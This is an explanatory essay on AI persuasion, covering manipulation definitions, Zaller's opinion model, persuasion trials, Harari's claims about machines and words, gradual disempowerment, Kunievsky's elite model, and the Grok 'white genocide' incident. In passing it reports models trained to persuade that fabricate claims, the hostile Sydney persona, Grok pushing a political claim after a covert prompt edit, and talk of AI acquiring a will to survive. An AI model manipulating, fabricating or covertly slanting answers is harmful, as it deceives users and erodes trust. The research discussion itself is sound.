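# AI Persuasion and the Influence of Human Leaders and Media

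## Persuasion, manipulation and how their effects are measured

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people believe, prefer or do by communicating with them. Most research on it concerns large language models, which are AI systems trained on text to produce language in reply to a prompt, and chatbots, which are language models that people converse with. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), hundreds of millions of people now encounter AI-generated content every day through chat assistants, social media, customer service and companion apps. Much of this content's influence on them is harmless or useful.

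AI persuasion is a subject for political science and psychology as much as for computer science. Politicians, scholars, clergy and editors have long depended on their ability to persuade strangers, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari argues that machines are now taking over that ability. Judging whether he is right partly requires measuring how much a machine's words influence people, compared with what, and for how long.

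### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion means changing what someone believes, prefers or does by communicating with them. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement. Suppose a town is about to vote on closing its high street to cars, and a canvasser wants a doubtful shopkeeper to vote yes. The canvasser might show her what shops in three similar towns earned before and after their streets closed, and persuade her because she finds the figures relevant. It would be manipulation to tell her, falsely, that every other shop on the street has signed up, and count on her not wanting to be the only holdout.

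Definitions of persuasion and manipulation vary. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, treats manipulation as a harmful subset of persuasion. It contrasts manipulation with rational persuasion, which offers facts and reasons and succeeds only if the evidence holds up when the listener examines it. The study also separates harm in the process from harm in the outcome. If a canvasser lies to a shopkeeper to get her to vote yes, the lie wrongs her even if she sees through it and votes no. It also harms her in its outcome only if it works and a yes vote is bad for her.

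Philosophers have not settled on a definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) groups most proposals into three families, each with counterexamples. The first treats manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, for instance by staying hidden, but this excludes nagging and peer pressure, which the target notices. The second treats it as trickery, but charm is hard to fit in because the charmer need not create any false belief. The third treats it as pressure, which leaves out quiet deceit. Some philosophers count influence as manipulation if it fits either of two accounts. This covers more cases but does not explain what they have in common. The working definition above also combines accounts this way and has the same weakness.

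Presenting only selected facts, all of them accurate, falls between persuasion and manipulation. Suppose shop takings rose in two of three towns and fell in the third, and a canvasser shows a shopkeeper only the two where they rose. The figures are true and she reasons about them properly, but the canvasser has arranged her conclusion in advance by choosing what she sees. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry allows that merely selecting accurate information might be manipulative. It also discusses a common defence, that some selection is unavoidable. A surgeon, for example, has to mention either the 90 per cent survival rate or the 10 per cent death rate first. The reply is that passengers on a crowded train cannot help bumping into each other, but this does not excuse one who deliberately shoves a rival out of the door. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers still disagree about where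 legitimate influence ends. This kind of selection is also hard to catch in a chatbot's output, because a fact-checker who goes through the claims one by one will find that each is true.

### How a few speakers have reached many people

For most of modern history, a person needed an office, a reputation, a printing press or, later, a transmitter to address a large public. Political scientists use the word "elites" for people whose position gives their words wide reach, such as politicians, officials, scholars, clergy and editors. Editors also decided which speeches, findings and letters reached readers, so someone without such a position had to convince an editor before reaching a large public.

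The political scientist John Zaller gave the most influential account of how this system moved opinion in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). In his account, elites set the terms of debate in the mass media, and a message changes a person's opinion only if the person first receives it, by coming across it and understanding it, and then accepts it. *The RAS Model* (Dobrzynska and Blais, 2005) summarises the theory as saying that reception depends mostly on how closely someone follows politics, while acceptance depends on whether the message fits the values that person already holds. People who follow politics closely are also better at noticing when a message conflicts with their values. They often do so through a party cue, a signal of where a party or its leader stands, which supporters use to form their own view.

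The two stages multiply:

chance of changing an opinion = chance of receiving the message × chance of accepting it once received

In an invented example, a message that contradicts a party's line is aimed at three of its supporters. The one who follows politics closely has a 90 per cent chance of receiving it but, knowing where the party stands, only a 10 per cent chance of accepting it, so the overall chance of persuasion is 9 per cent. The one who barely follows the news has a 70 per cent chance of accepting the message if it arrives but only a 10 per cent chance of receiving it, which gives 7 per cent overall. The one in between has a 50 per cent chance of receiving it and a 40 per cent chance of accepting it, and is the most likely to be persuaded, at 20 per cent. Better arguments raise only the chance of acceptance, so they have no effect on people who never receive them.

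Another part of Zaller's model matters for interpreting experiments. The course handout *John Zaller's RAS Model* (short for "receive, accept, sample") lists it as two axioms: recently considered ideas come to mind fastest, and people answer survey questions by averaging whatever ideas are at the top of their heads. A survey answer is therefore a sample of what someone is thinking about at that moment and may not be a fixed conviction.

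The evidence for the model is mixed. Dobrzynska and Blais tested it on Canada's 1988 election, in which the main issue was a free trade agreement with the United States. Reception worked roughly as Zaller expected, with 65 per cent of the most politically aware third of voters knowing where the parties stood, against 30 per cent of the least aware third. Acceptance did not work as he expected, because among voters who had received the messages, the well informed were no better than the rest at matching their view of the agreement to their values. Dobrzynska and Blais suggest that an intense enough campaign lets nearly everyone make the connection, but they concede that this is a single case.

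Two decades later, in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, Zaller (2012) defended the receive-and-accept core of his account but judged that his original book had overstated how much of public opinion elites shape. Politicians often guess what voters will want and say that, so they are sometimes following opinion when they appear to lead it. Zaller also took seriously the political scientist Gabriel Lenz's finding that party supporters adopt their leaders' positions on major issues but give those positions little weight when they vote. A measured change in opinion, whoever caused it, may therefore not change behaviour.

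### How a chatbot comes to argue for a side

An ordinary chatbot can write a case for almost any position if the user asks for one. Harari and others worry about chatbots as persuaders when someone other than the user has chosen the position. There are two main ways to arrange this.

The easier method is the system prompt, a block of standing instructions that an operator gives a chatbot before the conversation starts. TDWI (2026), a data and analytics education organisation, describes a common commercial use, in which a company tells its customer service chatbot to stay on topic and never discuss competitors, and the customer never sees the instruction. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, tells developers in its documentation that the system prompt takes priority over what the user types and applies to every turn of the conversation. An operator can therefore make a chatbot favour one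 side by writing a paragraph of instructions.

A language model can slant a summary even when its instructions don't mention slanting. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) gave a range of language models six facts about a decision, three favourable and three adverse. They changed only the system prompt, which asked either for a neutral summary or for one on behalf of an institution with a goal such as raising enrolment. When given a goal, the models rarely dropped a fact, but they tended to put the favourable facts earlier and to word all the facts more favourably to the goal. This is a milder form of the selective canvasser's method. The study measured the slant of the text, not its effect on readers.

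Post-training is further training that shapes how a finished model behaves. It changes the model itself, whereas a system prompt only adds to what the model reads. To make a model more persuasive, developers reward replies that shift a listener's stated belief, which makes such replies more likely. A looser version leaves the model unchanged and adds a second model, trained on past conversations, to pick the draft reply it predicts will persuade the user most. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) also count this selection method as post-training in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Both versions need either data on what has persuaded people before or a stand-in for people, and both take more skill than writing a system prompt.

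A model rewarded only for changing minds earns the same reward whether it persuades honestly or dishonestly. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small models on that reward alone, and the number of fabricated claims rose more than fourfold. The audience was another AI model, so the result is evidence about what the training encourages, but not about whether people would have believed the fabrications.

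Developers use the same tools to keep models neutral. Anthropic has published sample character traits for its chatbot Claude that include answering political questions so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal. The company also trains Claude on a long statement of intended values, but concedes in *Claude's constitution* that the model's behaviour may not always match it. Someone talking to a chatbot usually cannot see which side, if any, an operator or developer has given it.

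### What a persuasion trial measures

Researchers measure persuasion with randomised trials. They ask participants how much they agree with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100, then randomly assign some of them, the treated group, to talk with a chatbot that argues for the statement. The others, the control group, do something else. Afterwards everyone answers the question again. Because assignment is random, the two groups are similar on average in age, politics and how easily they change their minds, and any news that breaks during the study reaches both. If their final answers differ by more than chance would produce, the conversation caused the difference.

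Let the statement be "The town should close its high street to cars". Mean agreement at the end is 58 in the treated group and 50 in the control group. The effect is

58 − 50 = 8 percentage points

An average shift of 8 points could mean that everyone moved by 8 points, or that one person in ten moved by 80 and nobody else moved. It does not mean that 8 per cent of the participants changed sides.

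Studies use different scales, so researchers often convert effects into standard deviations. The standard deviation is a measure of how widely answers spread around their mean. If it is 25 points here, the effect is

8 ÷ 25 = 0.32 standard deviations

Dividing a trial's effect by the standard deviation of its responses makes results on different scales comparable. An effect of 8 points with a standard deviation of 25 comes to 0.32, and so does an effect of 0.48 on a seven-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.5. But the converted figure also depends on how closely people agreed to begin with. In a group with a standard deviation of 16, the same 8 points would count as 0.5, although nobody had moved any further. Relative figures need similar care, because a chatbot whose effect rises from 8 points to 10 has become 25 per cent more persuasive but moves average opinion by only 2 more points.

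The choice of control group matters as much as how the effect is calculated. Hackenburg and colleagues compared people who had talked with a persuasive chatbot to people who had had no persuasive conversation, so their effects include everything the conversation did. In the study by Akbulut and colleagues, the control group read information cards that leaned towards one side, so the effects include only what the chatbot added beyond the slanted cards. An 8-point effect would therefore be more impressive in the second study than in the first.

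If Zaller is right that people answer from the top of their heads, a question asked straight after a conversation will partly measure whatever the chatbot has just mentioned. This is why Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again a month later, and why Akbulut and colleagues added tasks in which participants could commit money to their new position. Neither check shows whether a chatbot persuaded honestly, since good evidence and a lie could both produce a shift of 8 points, so Akbulut and colleagues counted manipulative tactics in the conversations separately.

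### Survey experiments and field experiments

Most trials of AI persuasion are survey experiments, in which paid participants receive a message or have a conversation as part of a questionnaire. A field experiment is a randomised trial conducted in everyday life. For example, a campaign might offer its chatbot to a random half of the voters on a list, and a pollster might later interview people from both halves without mentioning the chatbot.

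In Zaller's terms, a survey experiment nearly guarantees reception, because participants have agreed to take part and are paid. Its result therefore mainly shows whether people accept an argument once they have attended to it. A field experiment measures reception and acceptance together. Suppose one voter in twenty takes up the campaign's offer, and those who do move by the same 8 points as in the survey. The average effect across the whole list is then 8 ÷ 20, or 0.4 points. The 8 points measure a chatbot's effect on someone who listens, while the 0.4 points measure what the campaign would gain by offering it.

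There are good reasons to expect AI persuasion to have a smaller effect in everyday life than in studies. Bengio and colleagues note that getting content in front of people often costs more than producing it, that being wrong has more serious consequences in real life than in a study, and that people outside the laboratory also hear opposing views. Hackenburg and colleagues say it remains unclear whether people would keep up long political discussions with a chatbot outside a survey. Their participants talked for seven turns on average when two were enough to earn the fee, which suggests some interest in such discussions, though they had already signed up for a study.

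Detecting small effects also requires large samples. With a standard deviation of 25, a simple comparison needs about 150 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 8 points, and about 61,000 in each group for an effect of 0.4 points. A field experiment that finds no effect may therefore have been too small to detect one. Research on manipulation also faces ethical limits. Akbulut and colleagues debriefed their participants with a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz, which a researcher cannot easily do for voters who never knew they were in a study.

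## Harari's view that machines are taking over the human power of words

Yuval Noah Harari argues that the power to organise society by speaking and writing is passing from people to machines. This claim is far broader than what a persuasion trial measures, which is the effect of one conversation on one person's opinion. Harari trained as a historian of medieval warfare, became famous with *Sapiens*, a history of humankind, and has made this argument in essays, interviews and lectures since 2023. He stated it most compactly in a January 2026 talk at Davos, the Swiss resort where political and business leaders meet each year. Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026) includes the transcript.

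### The argument at Davos

The talk and the discussion after it add up to this argument:

1. Humans came to dominate the planet because words let strangers cooperate in huge numbers.
2. Machines can already use words better than people can, or soon will.
3. Whatever consists of words will therefore pass to machines.

Harari used an army to illustrate the claim about cooperation. Engineers can build weapons and soldiers can use them, but someone first has to use ideology or religion to convince thousands of strangers to fight on the same side. He named law, books and religion among the things that machines will take over. He discussed Judaism in the most detail because, in his account, it gives final authority to the words in its books and gives people authority only for learning them. No human can remember every word of every Jewish book, but an AI system easily can. He asked what happens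 to such a religion when a machine is the greatest expert on its texts.

He then told his audience that the basic idea of Davos is that people can "change the world just by talking". He contrasted engineers and soldiers, who take action, with philosophers, scholars and political leaders, who work by saying things. As an author and lecturer, he counted himself in the second group, and he said that "maybe we've reached the end of that road". He raised this as a question about the coming decade and did not claim that words had already lost their influence.

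The claim about cooperation is the best supported part of the argument and also the oldest, since Klein (2026), in *Yuval Noah Harari on Donald Trump's Core Delusion*, calls cooperation the one major topic of Harari's books. In an interview published by the IMF (2024), Harari pointed to the trade network that joins almost all of the world's 8 billion people, and said that shared stories create the trust it needs. But traders also cooperate because both sides profit, and soldiers fight partly for pay or from fear of punishment. Harari answers that money is itself a story people agree to believe. Even if he is right about money, cooperation depends on more than words, so a machine that uses words better than people do would not automatically take over everything that words helped to build.

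The claim that machines will use words "better" conflates several abilities. Machines already remember far more text than any person, and Harari expects an AI to beat him as an author in two, five or ten years. But his conclusion about politicians and scholars depends on the ability to move strangers to act, which a person can lack despite knowing every statute and writing good prose. Persuasion experiments try to measure this ability.

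### What changed between 2023 and 2026

Harari brought the idea to a wide public in April 2023 with an essay in *The Economist*, *AI has hacked the operating system of human civilization*. He wrote that almost all human culture is made of language. He argued that human rights, gods and money exist because people told stories and wrote laws about them, so software that masters language has broken into the system on which civilisation runs.

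Most of the dangers he listed in 2023 involved persuasion. Machines could mass-produce political content and fake news, write scripture for new cults, and debate online with people who took them for human. They could feign intimacy with millions of people and use it to win votes or sell products. People might also rely on a single AI adviser as an "oracle" and then see no reason to read a newspaper. He argued that democracy is a conversation, and he wanted the law to make AI disclose that it is AI.

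By the time of his book *Nexus* (2024), Harari was emphasizing the positions machines occupy more than what they tell the public. In Gardels's interview *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, he gave the example of the best corporate tax lawyer in the United States. In the savannah this lawyer would be weaker than any lion, but knowing how to use the American legal system gives the lawyer more power within it than all the world's lions. Harari argued that AI will gain power in the same way, as banks use it to decide on loans, companies to choose staff and universities to admit students. He considered these "AI bureaucrats" a more serious danger than the rebellious robots in films. He also described the AI systems of 2024 as idiots outside one narrow field. That description no longer fits the leading chatbots, but his argument does not depend on AI being so limited.

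Harari's 2026 Tanner Lecture at Oxford linked AI's power to persuade with the institutional roles it could take over. The video's description, reproduced in Video Highlight's *AI has hacked the code of human civilization*, calls AIs "native bureaucrats". In Sina's *尤瓦尔·赫拉利最新演讲* (2026), an edited Chinese translation, Harari argues that officials, bishops, rabbis, accountants and bankers all do the same job of building trust between strangers. They do it with words and records, which tire people out but suit AI. If AI systems take over that job, people might stop trusting one another and trust only algorithms.

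In October 2026, in a London conversation with the journalist Maria Ressa, Harari again said that AI would take over everything made of words. But he now saw the race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more intelligent than people, as the most urgent concern. His reason, according to The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026), was that history and evolution offer no case of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. He added that humans are still in control and can stay so if they make the right decisions. This warning is separate from his argument about language, because a vastly more intelligent system would be hard to control even if society did not run on words, and machines could take over much of the world's paperwork without being superintelligent.

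### Agents and tools

Harari has insisted since *Nexus* that AI is an agent and not a tool. In Jiménez Barca's *Yuval Noah Harari* (2026), a July interview for the newspaper *El País*, he defined a tool as something a person fully controls, however dangerous, and an agent as something that makes decisions. A knife is a tool because it cannot decide whether to cut salad or kill someone. He said AI can also invent, citing AlphaGo, Google's program for the board game Go, which beat the world champion in 2016 with a new way of playing.

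An agent in this sense does not need to be conscious. According to Sina's account of the Oxford lecture, Harari compared two coffee machines. One is a tool that makes coffee when somebody presses a button. The other has watched its owner for weeks, predicts that she wants an espresso and makes it before she asks. The next day it offers her a drink it has invented. Harari said that, as far as he knew, nobody sold such a machine yet.

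The distinction affects who is responsible for a persuasive message. People chose what a printing press printed, so readers could hold the author or the printer to account. Harari's main example of an agent already at work is the social media algorithm. Companies set their algorithms to keep people on the site, and the algorithms found that hatred, fear and greed did this best. He told Gardels that nobody at Facebook or YouTube had instructed the algorithms to spread outrage.

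That example supports Harari less than it seems to. The companies chose the goal and sold advertising on the attention it brought, while the algorithms found ways to reach it. Likewise, when an operator instructs a chatbot through its system prompt to support one side in a referendum, the chatbot picks its own arguments. That makes it an agent by Harari's definition, but the operator is still using it as a tool. Power passes from people to machines only if the machines also come to set the goals, or if nobody can correct them any longer. Harari said at Davos that AI agents can acquire a will to survive, which would matter here, but he gave no example.

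The political scientist Henry Farrell instead treats AI systems as equivalents of earlier large systems of information and coordination, such as markets and bureaucracies, according to the Blavatnik School of Government (2026), which hosted a lecture by him. A market also produces results that nobody chose or foresaw, and economists can explain them without supposing that the market wants anything.

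### Words that begin in a machine

Harari said at Davos that, until now, every word in a person's mind came from that person or another human. He predicted that soon "most of the words in our minds will originate in a machine". As evidence, he gave an anecdote he had heard that day, that AI systems had coined the name "the watchers" for humans.

At Oxford he compared thoughts to furniture, which craftsmen used to make and machines now mostly produce. InternetUA's *Харарі попередив про нову загрозу ШІ* (2026) reports that he did not consider machine-made thoughts bad in themselves. He thinks they endanger people who identify with the thoughts in their heads, because whatever produces those thoughts then controls who those people are. He therefore tells people to look for the part of themselves that is not words. At Davos he gave pain, fear and love as examples, and said there was no evidence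 so far that AI feels any of them.

The prediction is plausible about the text people will read but less convincing about what they will think. Language models learn from human writing, so much of what they pass on came from people, and Harari's 2023 essay accepted that AI would probably imitate people at first. In Zaller's terms, a voter could also receive mostly machine-written messages and still not accept them. InternetUA mentions research that found expressions typical of AI spreading in people's own language, but people can pick up vocabulary from AI text without adopting the opinions in it.

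### Culture without human hosts

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) develops a similar worry more systematically. It describes how humanity could lose its influence over the economy, culture and the state through step-by-step automation, without any machine plotting to seize power.

Their account of culture borrows from evolutionary theory. Ideas, practices and values compete to spread, and until now all of them have needed people to create them, pass them on and choose among them. This dependence gave people some protection. Useful ideas, such as a recipe or a way of settling disputes, often spread because the communities that held them did well. Harmful ideas spread too, but those that badly damaged a community tended to disappear when it failed.

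The printing press and the video camera changed how people made and shared culture, but both still needed people. AI could replace people as authors, distributors and the audience that decides what survives. Kulveit and colleagues expect this to happen without anyone deciding on it. People adopt AI even where the best humans still do better work, because its output is cheap and can suit each reader, and because chatbots can be patient when friends and teachers often cannot. Ideas may then succeed because machines process and transmit them easily. Machines could keep a harmful ideology going even after it had ruined human communities.

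Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the resulting text entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then make other companies' models behave similarly. The researchers call the actual harm small. The case also shows humans still doing the selecting, because people spread Sydney when they found it fascinating, and companies now usually adjust their chatbots to keep it from returning.

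Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of loss. In relative disempowerment, human culture may flourish as never before but matter less. They compare this to Indigenous cultures in North America, which have gained new means of expression and wider distribution yet remain marginal within modern states. They do not regard this outcome as obviously bad in itself, but people would have far less control over culture's direction. In absolute disempowerment, people no longer understand or benefit from the culture around them, and may become a resource in contests between machine-run networks.

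This version needs fewer assumptions than Harari's, because machines do not have to want anything or to outdo the best human speakers. It also explains why institutions would hand over their work, since those that keep people in charge lose to competitors that do not. It does assume that AI keeps improving. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption they share. How much people stand to lose also depends on how well the need for human hosts protected them before, and Kulveit and colleagues themselves call that protection far from perfect.

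### Skill, office and trust

Harari's argument is weakest where it moves from machines' skill with words to their taking over the power of words. Even if a language model drafts a clearer parking bylaw than any town councillor could, the draft becomes law only if the council votes for it. A judge's sentence sends someone to prison because a judge pronounced it, however badly it is written. Party cues also depend on who gives them. A chatbot might explain the party's position better than the leader does, but it cannot change that position unless supporters accept that it speaks for the party.

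Harari answers a related objection, that law and religion are more than words. He says people have always disagreed over whether the letter or the spirit matters more, and that this will become a disagreement between humans and machines. In his view, machines will master the letter, and humans will keep whatever lies beyond words, such as love. But this division leaves out offices. An office is an arrangement among people about whose words count, so nobody acquires one just by writing better than the person who holds it.

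The argument therefore depends on a further premise, that people will give machines these positions or will trust machines so much that the positions stop mattering. Harari's example of the lawyer supplies part of this premise, because the lawyer's power comes from a position in the legal system. So does the question he asked at the end of his Davos talk, whether countries will recognise AIs as legal persons. A legal person can own property and bring lawsuits. Corporations are legal persons in many countries, as are some rivers in New Zealand, but humans make decisions for them, whereas AI systems could make their own. Harari warned leaders that in ten years it would be too late to choose, because somebody else would have decided for them.

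If people can still choose whether to give machines' words authority, skill with language is not enough for machines to take over. But people could hand over that authority in practice without any change in the law. A loan officer who approves whatever the software recommends still has the formal power to decide but no longer uses it. A politician who reads out a speech written by a chatbot gives up less, because the audience may be responding to the person as much as to the text.

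### Human work and better advice

Irene Tracey, the neuroscientist who chaired the Davos session, objected that people value human work even when machines can do it better. A robot that beat Usain Bolt over 100 metres would impress people less than Bolt does, because they care about the struggle behind his achievement. People still enjoy the Olympics although some animals and machines outperform the athletes. She thought the same might hold for writing, and told Harari that she would value his book more than one by an AI.

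Harari replied that people had always known that cheetahs run faster, so they defined themselves by thinking rather than running. He then asked her to imagine choosing between two financial advisers, a woman whose life story the client can sympathise with and an AI that has no life story or emotions but gives better advice. "Which one will you follow?" he asked.

Spectators care about who runs a sprint, whereas an investor mostly wants the return and would take it from anyone. Voters value political speech for both reasons. A voter who wants to know what a tax plan will cost her is like the investor, and might reasonably prefer the machine. But a voter who wants someone to promise to repeal the tax, and to face the voters if it stays, needs a person or a party. Harari's example also assumes that the machine's advice is better. An investor can check that against her returns after some years,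 but a voter can seldom test political advice so clearly. Tracey's point therefore applies more strongly to leaders who can make commitments than to commentators who mainly supply information.

The philosopher Slavoj Žižek questions Harari's idea of language. In *Harari's 2030s* (2026), he agrees that humanity as people have known it is ending, but asks whether language with no subject behind it still functions as language. He also doubts that language only calculates and expresses emotion. That list leaves out promises, for example, whose point is to bind the speaker. A chatbot can produce the sentence "I will repay you on Friday", but this creates no debt unless some person or company is answerable for it.

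Žižek's fuller argument, in *Why Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Subject*, draws on the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan. He describes AI as "knowledge without a knower", which people nonetheless address as if it were a master. This partly supports Harari's view, because a machine may not need real authority if its users imagine that it has some. Žižek imagines an AI religious adviser converting a man who believes it is a person, and suggests that the man's faith would be indistinguishable from faith inspired by a priest. But in his account, the master is the corporation or individual who controls the algorithm, not the machine.

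## The view that AI strengthens those who control it

If the master is whoever controls the algorithm, as Žižek suggests, then humans keep the power to persuade with words, but fewer of them hold it. Campaigns and newspapers that own good language models, or can afford to use them heavily, gain influence, while those without them lose it. Jack Clark, who himself helps control AI as a co-founder of Anthropic, warned in *Import AI 462* in June 2026 that if AI can out-persuade people, "those who control AI can change society".

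*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), a series of experiments in which chatbots changed more minds than debaters and professional canvassers did, describes two ways AI persuasion could strengthen those who control it. Companies, campaigns and governments that already spend heavily on influence could replace the persuaders they now hire with chatbots. Alternatively, power could go to the chatbots' developers, who can decide which positions a chatbot will argue for even if both sides in a referendum rent the same one. Listeners may be poor at noticing this. In the experiments, participants' suspicion that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate.

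Rich users' gains depend largely on how much it costs to change opinion. Suppliers already have people using their chatbots, so their gains depend on how well they can steer those chatbots.

### A ruling elite that can pay to move opinion

Nadav Kunievsky (2025), in *Polarization by Design*, used a mathematical model to ask what a ruling elite would do if persuasion became cheaper. The elite here is whoever governs. In each period it must choose between two policies, which might be high tariffs and low tariffs. Circumstances determine which one it wants, and it does not know in advance which it will want next. It can carry out a policy only with majority support. Three quantities describe its problem:

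- p is the share of the public that supports high tariffs.
- H is the benefit to the elite of getting the policy it wants in one period.
- c(x) is the cost of moving support by x, so that going from 35 to 50 per cent costs c(0.15).

The cost is the same in both directions and convex, so each further step costs more than the one before. Kunievsky reasons that changing the minds of a small group is much easier than changing those of a whole society. It does not matter whether the elite wants the best policy for everyone or the most profitable one for itself.

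In the last period, with no future to plan for, the elite does nothing if the majority already agrees with it. Otherwise it moves support just to 50 per cent, where the model lets it choose the policy, provided that this costs less than H. The largest shift worth paying for, Δ, is the one that costs exactly H. If the cost is c(x) = kx² and H = 1, then

Δ = √(H ÷ k) = √(1 ÷ k)

Here k is the price of persuasion. The elite will move opinion by at most 20 percentage points when k is 25, and by at most 50 points when k is 4.

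| Support at the start | Shift needed to reach 50% | Cost at k = 25 | Cost at k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 0.15 | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| 25% | 0.25 | 1.56 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.40 | 4.00 | 0.64 |

Success is worth 1 to the elite, so at the higher price it raises support from 35 to 50 per cent but does not try to persuade a public that starts at 25 per cent. At the lower price it raises support to 50 per cent in both cases, and would do so even if 90 per cent of the public opposed it.

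### Why a divided public is useful

The less obvious result concerns an elite that already has its majority. Suppose it wants high tariffs, 70 per cent of the public agrees, and it is equally likely to want high or low tariffs next period. It also cares about the next period as much as this one. If it does nothing now and later wants low tariffs, it will have to move opinion by 20 points. It can reduce that cost by lowering support today to some level q, which minimises

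k(0.7 − q)² + ½ × k(q − 0.5)²

The first term is the cost of moving support today. The second is the cost of moving it the rest of the way to 50 per cent, multiplied by the one-in-two chance of needing to. The sum is smallest at q = 0.633, so the elite lowers support from 70 to about 63 per cent. It keeps its majority and cuts its expected costs by a third, because two small moves cost less in total than one large one when costs are convex.

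Kunievsky proves that the same pull operates over an unlimited number of periods, with a single elite never moving opinion away from an even split. He also concludes that cheaper persuasion speeds up the drift, but his proof supports a narrower claim, because it lowers the cost of the current move while holding the value of future positions fixed. In the example above, k multiplies both terms, so it doesn't affect where the minimum lies. A lower cost does lead the elite to act from more starting points. It would leave opinion at 70 per cent when k = 100, but would move it when k = 25. Kunievsky's numerical solutions also show the range of such starting points widening as persuasion gets cheaper.

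He calls this result a "polarization pull", but it concerns only how evenly people divide on one question. A country can divide evenly over tariffs without the two sides disliking each other. The result also implies, oddly, that the elite pays to persuade some of its own supporters to stop backing the policy it is carrying out. A party could hardly do this through its leader's speeches, because supporters take those as signals of the party's position, so it would need a channel whose slant they did not notice.

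### Why rivals may entrench opinion

If one elite can shift public opinion at little cost, so can its opponent. Kunievsky therefore adds a second elite, which takes turns in office with the first and always wants the opposite policy. Suppose elite A governs now and elite B governs next, with k = 25 and 60 per cent support for the high tariffs that A wants. If A does nothing, B will get whichever policy it prefers, because overturning the majority would cost it only 0.25. But if A spends 0.25 to raise support to 70 per cent, B would have to spend 1 to gain 1, and in the model it leaves opinion alone. An elite without a rival would instead have lowered support to about 57 per cent.

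Kunievsky calls the 70 per cent position a "semi-lock" because it protects A only half the time. If circumstances change and A comes to prefer low tariffs, B will want high ones and the entrenched majority will suit B. A's expected gain is therefore 0.5, which still exceeds the 0.25 it gave up.

Competition between elites keeps the public more united only while persuasion remains fairly expensive, because lower costs weaken the lock. At k = 4, B would gain by reversing any majority short of unanimity, so A would have to raise support from 60 to 100 per cent. That would cost 0.64, more than the expected gain, which is still 0.5, so A does not try. In Kunievsky's numerical solutions for long contests, opinion settles near an even split once the cost is low enough.

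### Whether the price is falling

Kunievsky assumes that elites can buy changes in opinion and that AI is making them cheaper. He cites experiments on language models, but most of those measure acceptance by people who are already attentive. He also assumes that public opinion stays where the elite leaves it until somebody pays to move it again. The evidence for that is poor. *AI out-persuades expert humans* reports that an average shift of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9 when participants were contacted again after five to ten months. An elite that moved opinion as insurance would therefore have to keep paying to maintain the change. Finally, he assumes that only the elite in office can move opinion, which leaves out an opposition, a press and neighbours who argue back.

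Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, estimated the price directly. They spent about $200 on advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk with a political chatbot, and 55 people wrote to it. Each conversation cost $3.68, of which running the language model accounted for about 5 cents. Assuming that a conversation has the same lasting effect as in their survey experiments, 5 percentage points, they put the cost at

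$3.68 ÷ 0.05 ≈ $74 per persuaded voter

Paying people to take part lowered this to $53, and recruiting them through Prolific, a website for paid survey participants, lowered it to $48. The figure for ordinary video advertising was $100.

The apparent fall in price depends on assumptions that favour chatbots. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of an advertisement's effect in a survey would carry over to real life. The median answer was 14 per cent, but Chen and colleagues used the lowest, 1 per cent, for advertisements and assumed that chatbots would lose none of their effect. With the median answer, the same calculation gives about $7 per voter for advertising, far below any of the chatbot figures.

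The 5 cents is the more durable finding. A language model that cost nothing to run would have made each conversation only about 1 per cent cheaper, because nearly all the money was spent finding people willing to talk. Doubling the lasting effect of a conversation would help more, because it would halve the cost per voter. The chatbots in this study were only about as persuasive as campaign videos. Even with more persuasive models, recruitment would be a constraint. Fewer than 1 per cent of people who saw the paid offer on Meta went on to write two messages, and Prolific, which is cheaper, has only about 110,000 active users in the United States. AI has greatly lowered the cost of producing arguments, but Kunievsky's model depends on a fall in the cost of changing minds.

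### Grok and the power of an owner

A company can reach people who already use its chatbot without paying for their attention. Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly on his social media platform X when users tag it under a post. On 14 May 2025 it began raising "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. The phrase refers to an unfounded claim that white South Africans, especially farmers, are the targets of an extermination campaign. Nolan and Smith (2025), in *Elon Musk’s AI says it was ‘instructed by my creators at xAI’*, quote its reply to a user who asked how often the broadcaster HBO had changed its name. Grok answered the question and then added a paragraph about attacks on farms.

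xAI blamed an employee. According to Arab News (2025), the company said that someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic, and had got round its internal review. The change dated from 3:15 that morning, Pacific time.

There is good evidence that somebody changed Grok's instructions. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist, posted a photograph from a dog show, asked whether it was true, and received an answer about white genocide. She pointed out that chatbot replies normally vary, whereas these made nearly identical points whatever the question. They had also largely stopped by the next day. It is harder to check who was responsible. CNN's *A rogue employee was behind Grok's unprompted white genocide mentions* notes that xAI did not identify the employee. Grok told Nolan and Smith, when they asked, that its creators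 had directed it to accept the claim as real, but a chatbot can produce a plausible account of its own behaviour without any reliable record of the cause. Musk had made similar claims about South Africa, which gave people a reason to suspect him but does not show that he ordered the change. The replies were also too conspicuous to suit anyone trying to persuade the public quietly.

One edit, whoever made it, changed Grok's replies across X the same day. It changed the subject of the replies more than it changed Grok's position. The HBO reply, for example, reported that courts and experts attribute the attacks to general crime, and called the truth complex.

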